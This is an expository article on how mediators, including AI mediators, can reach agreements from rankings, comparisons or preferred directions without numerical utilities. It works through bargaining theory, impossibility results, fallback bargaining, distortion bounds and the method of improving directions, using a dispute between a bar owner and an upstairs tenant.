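# AI mediators that find agreements without asking for numerical utilities

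## What a mediator does, and why it might not ask for numbers

A mediator is a third party who helps people in a dispute reach an agreement that each of them is free to refuse. Human mediators do this in commercial disputes, in labour conflicts and between states. Computer scientists have also written programs that search for agreements by proposing terms and revising them as the parties react, and language models can now hold the conversation as well. Any mediator has to find out what the parties want. It can ask each party for numbers stating how much every possible outcome is worth to it, and then calculate an agreement from them. Or it can ask only for simple reactions, such as "I prefer this draft to that one" or "I accept", and use those to look for a deal. Reactions are easier for the parties to give, but they provide the mediator with less information.

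The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a United Nations treaty in force since September 2020, defines mediation as any process in which parties try to settle a dispute with the help of a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties". Morris-Sharma (2025), in *The Singapore Convention on Mediation*, contrasts this with arbitration, where the third party hears the case and then imposes a decision. A mediated settlement binds the parties because they chose to sign it. A court may still refuse to enforce it if the mediator hid circumstances that raised justifiable doubts about their impartiality and hiding them materially influenced one of the parties.

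Software is now used for both mediation and arbitration. In November 2025 the arbitration body AAA-ICDR (2025) launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. The parties check the system's account of their submissions, and a human arbitrator then revises the result where necessary and issues the award. Both parties must opt in at the start, but neither can reject the award simply because it dislikes the terms. In mediation, a party can reject the terms until the end. As Kıbrıs (2008) notes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one party can bring about disagreement alone.

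### A small dispute

Suppose a bar owner and the tenant who lives upstairs disagree about when the bar should close. A number x represents the closing time, from x = 0 for 8 pm to x = 1 for midnight, so 10 pm is x = 0.5. A party's *ideal outcome* is what it would choose if it decided alone, so the tenant's is 0 and the owner's is 1. If the talks fail, the tenant will go to court, which both expect to be slow and expensive. The court case is their *outside option*, meaning what each gets without an agreement. A proposal will fail if it leaves either of them worse off than going to court.

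An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. If closing time is the only issue, every time between 8 pm and midnight is Pareto-efficient, because any change that helps the tenant hurts the owner, and vice versa. The position of the loudspeakers could be a second issue. If moving them away from the stairwell would let the tenant sleep and make no difference to the owner, then a deal to close at 10 pm with the speakers where they are is inefficient, and a mediator who notices this can help the tenant without hurting the owner. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, hold that most real negotiations leave room for such gains, and that when there are many interlocking issues, the parties almost always need a mediator to find them.

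The tenant prefers 9 pm to 10 pm and 10 pm to 11 pm. This is an *ordinal preference*, a ranking of outcomes that leaves out how much better one is than another. A *cardinal utility* is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a party, and the differences between these numbers are meaningful in size. With cardinal utilities, the tenant could add that moving from 10 pm to 11 pm is three times as bad as moving from 9 pm to 10 pm. Economists usually define such comparisons through gambles, where a party's utility for a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of its utilities for the two. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so if u describes a party's preferences, a·u + b does too for any positive a and any b.

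### What a mediator can ask

The available questions differ mainly in how much they demand.

| Type of question | In the bar dispute | What the mediator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Value query | "From 0 to 100, how good is closing at 10 pm?" | A number, including strength of preference |
| Comparison query | "Would you rather close at 10 pm than at 11 pm?" | Yes, no or indifferent |
| Direction query | "Starting from this draft, which way should the terms move?" | A direction, but not how much the party cares |
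| Accept-or-reject vote | "Will you sign this draft?" | Whether the party takes it |
| Ranking | "Put these six drafts in order." | A full order, with no distances |

A direction query is more informative when there are several terms. If the mediator asks about closing time and the number of live-music nights together, the tenant might answer "mostly earlier, and slightly less music". Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, define the answer mathematically as the direction in which the party's utility rises fastest, scaled to length one to remove any information about intensity. They also point out that the mediator can estimate this direction without asking for it outright, by proposing small changes and asking the party to answer yes, no or "indifferent" to each.

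Votes and rankings suit a short list of complete deals. In *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024) studied a procedure in which two parties take turns offering an outcome from a fixed list. The other party accepts or rejects each offer, and nobody may make the same offer twice. Neither side states a number. A mediator can also work from a single draft and revise it after each round of reactions, which negotiators call the single negotiating text.

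A mediator that asks simpler questions has to ask more of them. Robu and Klein simulated mediated negotiations over 20 to 100 yes-or-no issues, some of which affected one another's value. The mediator needed roughly 4 to 5.5 times as many comparison queries as value queries. Value queries also let it pick the deal with the highest total utility, while comparisons yielded only the set of Pareto-efficient deals, with no way of adding up utilities to choose among them. Both methods required too many questions for people to answer. Even with value queries, the mediator needed about 60,000 of them for 50 issues, in the kind of problem that was easiest to break into parts. A program can answer that many questions, but the tenant will want to stop after a dozen or so.

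### Choosing a deal when the numbers are known

Numbers are attractive because theory can turn them into a recommendation. Write u₁(x) and u₂(x) for the parties' utilities from terms x, and d₁ and d₂ for their utilities from the outside option. The difference uᵢ(x) − dᵢ is party i's gain from agreeing. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of the gains:

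(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂)

A product falls to zero if either factor does, so the rule never leaves one party with nothing when both could gain. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, from 1975, looks instead at how far each party gets towards the best it could hope for. Let mᵢ be the highest utility party i could have in any agreement that the other would not refuse. The solution is the efficient outcome at which both parties receive the same share of their best possible gain:

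(u₁(x) − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂(x) − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

Both rules are efficient, both treat parties in identical positions identically, and neither result changes if someone rescales a party's utilities from u to a·u + b. They differ on what should happen when the options change. Nash required that removing options nobody had chosen should not change the agreement. If the parties settle on 10 pm and the city then bans closing after 11, they should stay at 10. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that the lost options may matter, since the ban has lowered the owner's best possible outcome. They required instead that when new options appear and the other side's best possible outcome stays the same, a party should never end up worse off. Exactly one rule satisfies each set of requirements.

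Kıbrıs describes a case in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1. The EU wants it low and the candidate wants it high. With utilities of 1 − t and t, and zero for both if the talks fail, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both select a tariff of 0.5. If the candidate's utility is √t instead, which makes it more averse to risk, Nash gives 0.33 and Kalai-Smorodinsky 0.38. The candidate ranks tariffs as before but gets a worse deal. Under both rules, the outcome therefore depends on the shape of the utility function as well as the order of the options, and the mediator has to rely on the parties to report that shape.

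### Why a mediator might do without them

People often can't put numbers on their preferences. The tenant knows that 9 pm is better than 10 pm, but may not know whether 10 pm is worth 60 or 75. Hazon and colleagues note that researchers have long criticised numerical utilities as mentally taxing and hard to elicit, and that rankings are easier for people to supply. Researchers have also measured how unstable people's stated weights are in disputes that language models mediate. Rankings can be enough to reach a deal. When Hazon and colleagues had 150 people use the take-turns procedure, pairs tended to reach the outcome that theory predicts from their rankings, even though they often didn't follow the strategies it prescribes. Those participants could see each other's rankings, which people in real disputes usually can't.

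Even if the tenant and the owner both produce numbers, the tenant's 70 and the owner's 70 may not stand for the same amount of satisfaction. Some rules for choosing an agreement depend on the scale each side uses. Kıbrıs describes one that equalises the raw gains, and if the EU doubles all its numbers, that rule moves the tariff from 0.5 to 0.67, against the EU. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are unaffected by doubling, but they can change when the numbers keep their order and the gaps between them stretch unevenly. Gupta and colleagues expect this kind of distortion whenever a developer fits a utility function to someone's choices, as in the training of language models on human preferences. In a simulation with ten agents choosing positions on a plane, they squared the costs of half the agents, keeping the signs. Every agent's order of preferences stayed the same, but both solutions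 shifted to favour the agents with the inflated costs.

Privacy is a more practical worry. A party that reports how bad it would find the court case has told the mediator how poor a deal it would accept, and the other side can use this if it leaks. Kim argued in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* (December 2026) that confidentiality makes settlement possible, and that parties put it at risk when they paste case files and settlement proposals into unvetted commercial AI systems. Asking for less information only partly limits the damage. Comparisons between definite outcomes never reveal how strongly a party feels, but enough of them will reveal its whole ordering, including where the outside option sits in it.

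### How exaggeration pays

A party can also misstate its numbers on purpose. The figures below are this reference's own calculation, based on an example from Gupta and colleagues. The example uses costs, which are utilities with the sign reversed, so a party's gain is its cost in court minus its cost under the deal. Suppose the tenant's true cost is x², the owner's is (x − 1)², and the court case costs each of them 1. The two positions are symmetric, and both solutions give x = 0.5, or 10 pm.

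Now the tenant reports a cost of x instead of x². The order of the closing times is the same as before, since earlier is still better. The Nash solution maximises the product of the reported gains,

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − x)²) = x³ − 3x² + 2x

and the slope of this expression, 3x² − 6x + 2, is zero at x = 1 − 1/√3, about 0.42. For Kalai-Smorodinsky, each party's best possible gain is 1, so the rule sets the gains equal: 1 − x = 1 − (1 − x)². The answer is x = (3 − √5)/2, about 0.38. The bar now closes at about 9.41 pm under one rule and 9.32 pm under the other. The tenant's true cost falls from 0.25 to 0.18 or 0.15, and the owner's rises from 0.25 to 0.33 or 0.38.

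The lie works because it hides how cheap the tenant's first concessions are. At 10 pm the tenant has truly gained 0.75, the same as the owner, but claims to have gained only 0.5, and both rules compensate the party that appears to be doing badly. Other reports show how sensitive the result is:

| Tenant's reported cost | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| x² (true) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x | 0.42 | 0.38 |
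| √x | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| x⁴ | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The last line is the distortion that Gupta and colleagues use, and it backfires. Someone who reports x⁴ tells the mediator that anything up to about 10 pm hardly matters to them, so the mediator asks them to give way.

Earlier results collected in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) show that this pattern is general. When two parties divide goods under either rule, and each one's order of preference is public, a party gains by reporting a less curved utility function, which amounts to acting less averse to risk. Under the Nash rule, reporting the least curved function allowed is the best choice whatever the other side does. If the owner in the bar dispute also reports a straight line, the two lies cancel and the terms go back to 0.5. A party loses from exaggeration when it answers honestly and the other side does not.

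How much harm misreporting does in practice depends on what each side knows. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) treats the choice of a reported utility function as a game. With several goods to divide, the game's stable outcomes include the allocations that a market would produce if both parties started with equal budgets and traded on their true preferences, so misreporting need not do much harm. The forum post *Lying in negotiations* considers a case where one party is honest and the other knows the honest party's utilities. The liar can then get any outcome that the rule would select for the honest party and some possible opponent, by reporting that opponent's utilities. For the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, this includes every deal that both sides prefer to no deal. According to the post, it is unclear how much a liar could gain if both parties'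 utilities are hidden.

If a mediator asks only how the parties rank the options, the tenant can't exaggerate how strong a preference is. In the bar dispute, that leaves the tenant little to lie about, since everyone already knows that the tenant wants early closing. But when a party's ranking is private, the party can lie about the ranking. For example, the tenant could pretend to hate the live music, then concede it in exchange for an earlier closing time.

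## What can and cannot be worked out from rankings and directions

A mediator that asks only for rankings or directions prevents some kinds of exaggeration, but it also misses agreements it could have found with numerical utilities. The loss is greatest with two parties, the usual number in mediation.

### Why two parties are the hardest case

In 1969 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that if an efficient rule for two parties depends only on how each ranks the outcomes, it must give one of them everything. The proof covers rules that, like the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, use only the parties' utilities and ignore what the outcomes are.

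Suppose closing time is the only issue in the bar dispute, and let x be the closing time on a scale from 0 at 8 pm to 1 at midnight. The tenant's utility is u = 1 − x and the owner's is v = x. Each gets 0 if they go to court. Every closing time then lies on the line u + v = 1, which economists call the frontier. It runs from (1, 0) at 8 pm to (0, 1) at midnight, with 10 pm at (0.5, 0.5).

Now replace u by u² and v by 1 − (1 − v)². Each new number rises from 0 to 1 as the old one does, so the tenant still wants early closing, the owner still wants late closing, and court is still worth 0. On the frontier 1 − v equals u, so the new utilities add up to

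u² + (1 − u²) = 1

and the frontier is the same line as before. The closing times have slid along it, though. 10 pm has moved to (0.25, 0.75), and the point (0.5, 0.5) now belongs to a closing time of about 9.10 pm.

A rule that works from utilities alone has the same line and the same outside option in both cases, so it must choose the same point. A rule that depends only on the parties' rankings must choose the same closing time. A rule that does both must choose a point that doesn't move when the numbers change, which requires u = u² and v = 1 − (1 − v)². Both equations hold only when u and v are each 0 or 1. Safra and Samet explain in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players* that this leaves four candidates, none of which is a compromise: going to court, the tenant's ideal outcome, the owner's ideal outcome, and the impossible point (1, 1), where both get their way.

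The argument assumes that the parties compare only definite outcomes. On the original scale, the tenant is indifferent between 10 pm for certain and a coin toss between 8 pm and midnight, since both are worth 0.5. On the new scale, 10 pm is worth 0.25 and the toss is still worth 0.5, so the tenant prefers the toss. One comparison query about a gamble can therefore distinguish the two scales. De Clippel (2009) emphasises that the Nash solution depends only on the parties' orderings if those orderings include gambles. But a mediator who asks about enough gambles is collecting cardinal utilities indirectly.

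### What changes with three parties

Shapley's result does not hold once there is a third party. For example, three business partners might be dividing a sum of money, with each getting nothing if they disagree. A mediator can look for three efficient deals such that each partner does no better than disagreement in one and is indifferent between the other two. As shares of the money, these deals are (0, ½, ½), (½, 0, ½) and (½, ½, 0). The partners can identify them by saying which deals they prefer and where they are indifferent, without stating any numbers.

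The pattern sets a level of one half for each partner, which adds up to more than the money available. The mediator then repeats the step from that level. Holding one partner at ½ leaves ¼ for each of the other two, so ¼ becomes the new level, and some money is left over. Holding one partner at ¼ gives a level of ⅜, and holding one at ⅜ gives 5/16. The levels alternate between too high and too low, and converge on one third each.

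Economists call this the Shapley-Shubik rule. Every step uses only indifference, so squaring one partner's utilities doesn't change the result. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, points out that the rule divides a single good equally among any three parties, so, unlike the Nash rule, it doesn't penalise a party for being risk-averse. It is also the only rule for three parties that is efficient, treats them symmetrically, depends only on their orderings and meets a weakened version of Nash's requirement that removing unchosen options should not change the outcome.

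With two parties, the same steps never converge. The levels start at (0, 0), and holding either side at its disagreement level gives the other everything, so they move to (1, 1). Holding either side at 1 then leaves 0 for the other, so the levels return to (0, 0). Safra and Samet extended the rule to more than three parties, where several sets of levels can fit the pattern at once. Their version takes the lowest or highest level for each party, depending on whether the starting point is feasible. The practical difficulty for a mediator is finding points of exact indifference, which takes many comparison queries at every step.

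### Why directions don't lead to the standard solutions

A direction query refers to the terms of the draft as well as to the parties' preferences, but this does not avoid Shapley's problem for the two best-known solutions. Gupta and colleagues proved that no method using only direction queries can find the Nash solution or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in every bargaining problem with smooth, convex costs.

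The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a method exists, and let ℓ(x) be one party's cost under terms x. Now apply an increasing function g to that cost, with slope g′ always positive. By the chain rule, the gradient of the new cost is g′(ℓ(x)) · ∇ℓ(x). This is the old gradient multiplied by a positive number, so it may be longer or shorter but it points the same way. A direction query scales the answer to length one, and the extra factor cancels:

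−∇g(ℓ) / ‖∇g(ℓ)‖ = −g′∇ℓ / (g′‖∇ℓ‖) = −∇ℓ / ‖∇ℓ‖

The party therefore gives the same answer about every possible draft in both problems. Since the method starts with the same question in each, the questions that follow are also the same, and so are the final terms. But both solutions can change when g is nonlinear, so for a suitable g the method must be wrong in at least one of the two problems.

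In the bar dispute, for example, both solutions moved later than 10 pm when the tenant's disutility changed from x² to x⁴. The tenant always answers "earlier" and the owner always answers "later" in both cases, so their answers can't distinguish the two problems. Comparison queries wouldn't help either, because the tenant ranks the closing times identically in both cases and finds court as bad as midnight. A randomized method would have the same chance of reaching each result in both problems, so it couldn't always be right either.

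Gupta and colleagues' result rules out two specific targets. A mediator that has only directions can still reach an efficient agreement, but it has to justify that agreement by another standard.

### Using facts about the outcomes

Both proofs transform the parties' utilities but keep the closing times fixed. A closing time of 10 pm is halfway between 8 pm and midnight whatever the tenant's utility function is. A mediator can use such facts. The method that Gupta and colleagues propose does so by giving a party's direction more weight the further the draft is from that party's ideal outcome.

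When the list of deals is finite, a mediator can count how high each party ranks each deal. If there are only five deals, a party's third choice remains its third choice when its utilities change but its ranking doesn't, whereas the same change can move points along a continuous frontier. *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives* (Kıbrıs and Sertel, 2007) finds that many rules can therefore work from rankings when the list is finite. It also proves that this is no longer true for infinite lists, even those whose deals can be numbered one by one. For example, there could be a deal for every whole number, positive or negative, with one party always preferring lower numbers and the other higher ones. Adding one to every deal's number leaves both rankings the same, so a rule that doesn't depend on the deals' names has no basis for choosing deal 7 over deal 8.

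The drawback is that the mediator depends on how someone has described the dispute. Distances change if the parties measure live music in hours instead of nights, and ranks change if someone adds a deal to the list.

### Falling back together

Suppose the tenant and the owner in the bar dispute have narrowed their options to five deals, and both would rather sign any of them than go to court.

| Deal | Tenant's rank | Owner's rank |
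|---|---|---|
| A: close at 9 pm, speakers stay | 1 | 5 |
| B: close at 10 pm, speakers moved | 2 | 3 |
| C: close at 10 pm, speakers stay, weekly noise inspections | 4 | 4 |
| D: close at 11 pm, speakers moved | 3 | 2 |
| E: close at midnight, speakers stay | 5 | 1 |

*Fallback bargaining* (Brams and Kilgour, 2001) describes a procedure in which the parties lower their demands together, one rank at a time. In round one, each accepts only its first choice, which is A for the tenant and E for the owner. In round two, the tenant also accepts B and the owner also accepts D, but they still have no option in common. In round three, the tenant adds D and the owner adds B. Both now accept B and D, so the procedure stops with those two options tied.

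The result is always efficient, because a deal that both parties preferred would have appeared in both sets earlier. It is also never in the bottom half of either ranking. With five deals, for example, the parties' top three choices must overlap, so they never go below their third choices and the mediator never has to ask how they rank the rest. Equivalently, the rule takes each deal's position in the ranking of the party that likes it less, and picks the deal whose position is highest. With two parties, it never selects more than two deals.

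Kıbrıs and Sertel show that fallback bargaining is the only rule for two parties that is efficient, ignores the names of parties and deals, and meets two further conditions. The first is that if someone finds a new deal that both parties like better than the worst they might get under the current result, both must end up better off. The second is that if both parties rank the chosen deals equally high, the choice must not change because one of them comes to like its favourite among those deals even more. Both are reasonable requirements for a mediator, but neither takes strength of preference into account. Fallback treats the step from a first choice to a second as equal to the step from a second to a third. It would still treat B and D as tied if the tenant could live with B but would have to move out under D.

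The outside option, which here is going to court, needs separate treatment from the deals. Suppose the owner has a strong legal case and ranks court second, just below E, while the tenant ranks it last. If court is treated as another item on the list, fallback stops at D in round three, even though the owner would rather sue. Kıbrıs and Sertel consider a version that first removes every deal that either party likes less than disagreement. This leaves only E, so the bar stays open until midnight. Because the owner's ranking of court decided the outcome, the owner has an obvious reason to overstate the case. Brams and Kilgour note that if both sides misreport their rankings, they risk getting the outcome that is worst for both, and think this may deter them.

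Whoever writes the list also has a lot of influence. Suppose the owner has no special legal advantage but adds four deals to the original five, identical to E except that the bar closes at 11.59, 11.58, 11.57 or 11.56 pm instead of midnight. The owner's top five are now E and these four. The tenant still ranks A, B, D and C first, in that order, and ranks 11.56 pm fifth. The two sides first overlap in round five, at 11.56 pm. By adding options that hardly differ from midnight, the owner has gained almost an hour over D and nearly two over B. Brams and Kilgour recommend the procedure for cases where someone can generate a set of "reasonable" alternatives. A mediator who uses it should control the list or get both sides to approve it before ranking begins.

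A party may also be unable to complete its ranking. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014) gives the example of someone who can't compare two piano teachers' offers before attending the trial lessons. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would accept a coin toss. A mediator that records "I don't know yet" as a tie may settle on a deal that the party later dislikes.

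### Taking turns with vetoes

Fallback needs someone to collect the rankings and run the rounds, but the parties can run Anbarci's take-turns procedure themselves. Nobody may repeat an offer, so each refusal removes a deal from the list, and the last one left becomes the agreement. With five deals, each side can refuse two offers before the last one, so a party can always avoid its two least favourite deals, even if it knows nothing about the other's ranking. In the bar dispute, the tenant can avoid C and E and the owner can avoid C and A, which leaves B and D.

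Hazon and colleagues worked out how to play when both sides know each other's rankings. If some deal is among the lowest-ranked for both, offer that. Otherwise offer the deal the other side likes least. The other side should accept an offer only if it is at least as good as the deal it can expect by refusing. If the tenant starts, play goes like this:

1. The tenant offers C, which neither side wants, and the owner refuses.
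2. The owner offers E, and the tenant refuses.
3. The tenant offers A, and the owner refuses.
4. The owner offers D, and the tenant refuses.
5. Only B is left, and it becomes the agreement.

In round three the tenant offers its favourite, A, knowing that the owner will refuse. The tenant loses nothing by this, because the owner can always block A, and the offer uses up one of the owner's refusals. If the owner makes the first offer instead, the same reasoning leads to D. Fallback left B and D tied, but here whoever makes the first offer gets the one they prefer.

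Hazon and colleagues prove that skilled play always leads to one of the deals chosen by the version of fallback that respects the outside option. A mediator can therefore get the same kind of compromise without imposing a result, by enforcing the rule against repeated offers. *Compromising on Compromise Rules* (2021) reaches this kind of compromise with shortlists, where one side names a fixed number of deals and the other picks one. If the owner has to name three of the five deals, its best list is C, D and E, and the tenant picks D. If the tenant makes the list, it names A, B and C, and the owner picks B.

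Hazon and colleagues ran an experiment with ten cases that differed in how strongly the two rankings conflicted. Some participants negotiated with each other and some with a program that followed the strategy above. The program did significantly better than the human negotiators. This is encouraging for automating the procedure, because earlier researchers had often found that programs playing such theoretically optimal strategies did badly against people. However, the strategy requires knowing the other side's ranking. If neither side knows the other's, no pair of strategies is best for both whatever the rankings turn out to be, and a cautious party can secure only the protection of its vetoes.

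### How much rankings can cost

Since rankings leave out strength of preference, a mediator who relies on them will sometimes choose a deal that is much worse overall than another on the list. Computer scientists measure this loss by *distortion*. For a given rule, they consider every set of costs that fits the parties' rankings, divide the total cost of the deal the rule chooses by the lowest total cost available, and take the worst case:

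distortion = the largest possible value of (total cost of the chosen deal) / (total cost of the best deal)

A distortion of 1 means the rule always finds the best deal. If researchers use utilities instead of costs, they invert the fraction.

Suppose there are only two possible deals, closing at 8 pm or closing at midnight. The tenant prefers 8 pm and the owner prefers midnight. The mediator wants the deal with the smallest total gap, where each party's gap is the number of hours between the deal and that party's ideal closing time. If the tenant's ideal is 8 pm and the owner's is just after 10 pm, the total gap is about 2 hours for 8 pm and 6 hours for midnight. If the tenant's ideal is just before 10 pm and the owner's is midnight, these totals are reversed. The rankings are the same in both cases, so whichever deal the mediator picks, its total gap may be about three times that of the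 other. Tossing a coin gives an average total gap of about 4 hours, twice that of the better deal.

Researchers call this the metric version of the problem because it treats the parties and the deals as points in a space, where the distance between a party and a deal measures how bad the deal is for that party. The mediator doesn't need to know the distances, but they must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin, 2026) traces how researchers found a rule that keeps distortion to at most 3 for any number of people and options, which is the best possible without using chance. For rules that use chance, *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) narrows the best possible distortion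 to between 2.1126 and 2.1248.

Researchers who use utilities instead of distances can put people on the same scale by requiring each person's utilities to add up to 1. Even then, as Cai and colleagues note, distortion grows with the number of options. Without this or a similar requirement, a rule that doesn't use chance can have unlimited distortion, since one party might care a million times more than the other. Distortion is therefore useful for judging a rule only if someone is willing to compare one person's numbers with another's, which working from rankings was supposed to avoid.

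With two parties, the bound of 3 in the metric version is also easy to meet. Let c be any efficient deal and o the deal with the lowest total cost. The parties can't both prefer o to c, so suppose the tenant likes c at least as much. Write T and O for the tenant's and the owner's distances from a deal. The distance between the two deals is at most T(o) + T(c), which is no more than 2T(o). The owner's distance from c is therefore at most O(o) + 2T(o), and

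T(c) + O(c) ≤ 3T(o) + O(o) ≤ 3 × (T(o) + O(o))

Every efficient deal passes this test, so Fallback passes it, and so does a rule that always gives the tenant its first choice. According to *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), choosing one party at random and giving it its favourite has a distortion of 3 − 2/n with n people. For two parties that is 2, the best that any rule can guarantee, yet few people in a dispute would call the result a fair settlement. Distortion measures the total, not how the parties share it, so it gives a two-party mediator little help in choosing which efficient deal to recommend. It is more helpful when many people have to agree on one of many drafts.

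### How much a few more questions help

Ranking m options takes roughly m × log₂ m pairwise comparisons, or about 660 for a hundred drafts, which may be too many to ask of each person. *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* studies a mediator that can ask each person for only t comparisons. Distortion then grows like m/t, so doubling the number of questions roughly halves it. No choice of questions improves on that rate, and the mediator can achieve it by asking all its questions in a single round.

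The form of the question also affects the distortion. A rule that uses only the totals from pairwise comparisons, such as "62% prefer draft 1 to draft 2", can't get below a distortion of 3. Cai and colleagues show that asking people which of three drafts they like best brings it down to 7/3. Their rule is based on a game in which one player draws two drafts from a lottery, the other player names a third, and a randomly chosen voter picks a favourite among them. The rule draws the final result from the lottery that is the first player's best defence.

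The mediator can also ask for a few numbers on top of the rankings. In the two-deal example, it can identify the better deal once it learns that the owner would ideally close just after 10 pm and the tenant at 8 pm. For larger problems, *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) shows that each person need only answer on the order of (log m)² value queries, where m is the number of options, to keep distortion below a fixed limit however long the list is. With 64 options, (log₂ 64)² is 36, though the exact number of questions also depends on a constant. Yes-or-no questions about strength, such as "is 9 pm worth at least twice as much to you as 11 pm?", work equally well. They are easier to answer than a request for a number, but the answers still give cardinal information.

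In some problems, asking each person for a single number removes most of the distortion. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (Filos-Ratsikas and Kalantzis, 2026) studies how to pair people off so that no two of them would rather leave their partners for each other. Distortion is unlimited with rankings alone, but one value query per person brings it down to 2. Getting below 2 requires the number of queries per person to grow at least like log n for n people, even if each query can depend on earlier answers. Queries help less when assigning n people to n jobs. Two value queries per person reduce distortion to around √n in that problem, a result that Ebadian and Shah build on in *Every Bit Helps*.

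All of these guarantees assume that people can state their values accurately as long as the mediator asks about only a few outcomes. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) questions that assumption and examines a mediator that has rankings and a prediction of each person's values. The mediator has to trade off how well it does when the predictions are right against how badly it can do when they are wrong.

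## Moving the terms in the directions the parties prefer

Rankings work well for a short list of finished deals, but prices, dates and shares can take any value within a range, so no list covers them all. For these terms, a mediator can start with one draft, ask each party which way it would like the draft to move, and revise it in small steps. The mediator then has to decide what to do when the parties disagree on the direction.

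### Steps that help both parties

Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen (1999), in *How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model*, proposed a procedure of this kind for two parties. Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations*, extended it to larger groups. Its usual name is the method of improving directions. Ehtamo, Hämäläinen and Koskinen, in *An E-learning Module on Negotiation Analysis*, describe it as a formal version of the single negotiating text, in which the mediator repeats three steps:

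1. Find the direction in which each party would most like to move from the current draft.
2. Choose a compromise direction. With two parties, this is the direction that bisects the angle between their preferred directions.
3. Look along the compromise direction for a new draft that both parties prefer to the current one.

The parties never state a utility. In the first and third steps, they answer questions like this one from Aalto University's *Method of Improving Directions*, "Which one of these two alternatives do you prefer, alternative A or B?" A web program called Joint Gains can act as the mediator. According to Aalto University's *Mediation Process*, the program finds a candidate draft and asks everyone whether they prefer it to the current one. If everyone does, the candidate replaces the current draft and the process starts again.

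For example, suppose the tenant and the owner in the bar dispute are negotiating about closing time and live music. Let x be the closing time, from 0 for 8 pm to 1 for midnight, and let y be the amount of live music, from 0 for none to 1 for five nights a week. The tenant wants both to be 0 and the owner wants both to be 1. The tenant minds the music more than the late closing, while the owner cares more about closing late. These costs fit that description:

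tenant: x² + 4y²

owner: 4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

The mediator doesn't know the formulas. It starts with a draft halfway between the two ideal outcomes, at (0.5, 0.5), where each party's cost is 1.25. The tenant's preferred direction is four parts less music to one part earlier closing, and the owner's is four parts later closing to one part more music. The direction that bisects them is equal parts later closing and less music. Moving the draft this way lowers both parties' costs until it reaches (0.8, 0.2), which means closing at 11.12 pm with one night of music a week. Each party's cost is now 0.8, and the deal is Pareto-efficient. Each party has given ground on the issue it cares about less and gained on the one it cares about more, and neither had to say how much it cares about them.

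Most of the evidence that people can use the method comes from role-play. Hämäläinen, Kettunen and colleagues tested it in role-play while helping to develop a new water-level policy for a regulated lake and river in Finland (*Evaluating a framework for multi-stakeholder decision support in water resources management*, 2001). Ehtamo and colleagues used Joint Gains in a university course, where students played a buyer and a seller negotiating price and delivery time.

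### How the starting draft can decide who wins

The method only takes steps that every party likes, so it stops when no such step exists. If closing time is the only issue, it stops at the first draft. For any closing time between 8 pm and midnight, the tenant wants the bar to close earlier and the owner wants it to close later, so the bar closes at whatever time the mediator wrote down first. Gupta and colleagues make this criticism of the method and of a similar one for trading goods.

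With two issues the draft can move, but the result still depends on where it starts. The table gives this reference's own calculations for the costs above, assuming each step goes as far along the compromise direction as both parties would like.

| Starting draft | Final deal | Tenant's cost | Owner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.48 pm, 1 night of music | 9.23 pm, a night of music every six weeks | 0.12 | 2.65 |
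| 10 pm, 2.5 nights | 11.12 pm, 1 night | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 11.12 pm, 4 nights | 11.52 pm, about 3 nights | 2.65 | 0.12 |

All three final deals are efficient, and both parties agreed to every step. An observer who checked only those two things would find nothing wrong with any of the deals.

Human negotiators only partly correct for a biased start. In *The Impact of a Biased Starting Position in a Single Negotiation Text* (Korhonen, Oretskin and colleagues, 1995), pairs of business students received a series of drafts for an employment agreement, each better for both sides than the one before. They could sign the last draft or continue negotiating by themselves. In the first experiment, in Helsinki, eight pairs received a first draft that favoured one side and later drafts that kept the bias. Seven of them signed a deal that favoured the same side. When the later drafts corrected the bias,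 the researchers detected no effect on the outcome. In a second experiment, in New Mexico, the students used their own preferences instead of assigned points, and 14 of 15 deals followed the initial bias.

Most of the pairs with a biased draft reduced the bias when they negotiated further, but they had trouble recognising it. In New Mexico, 12 of the 15 people the last draft disadvantaged noticed the bias, compared with 9 of the 15 it favoured. However, 10 of the 12 people with a neutral draft also thought it was biased. A mediator therefore can't rely on complaints to find out whether a starting draft was fair.

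One precaution is to start from several drafts. Ehtamo and colleagues point out that this produces several efficient deals, which show the parties roughly what range is available. The parties could then rank those deals and use a procedure such as fallback bargaining to choose one. The mediator would still influence the result by choosing the starting drafts, and would have to ask several times as many questions.

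### Weighting each direction by distance

Gupta and colleagues designed a method, the Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS), that doesn't stop at the first efficient draft it reaches. They presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Directions alone can't identify the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, so DiBS aims for a different outcome. The mediator needs to know each party's ideal outcome and the direction that party prefers at each draft.

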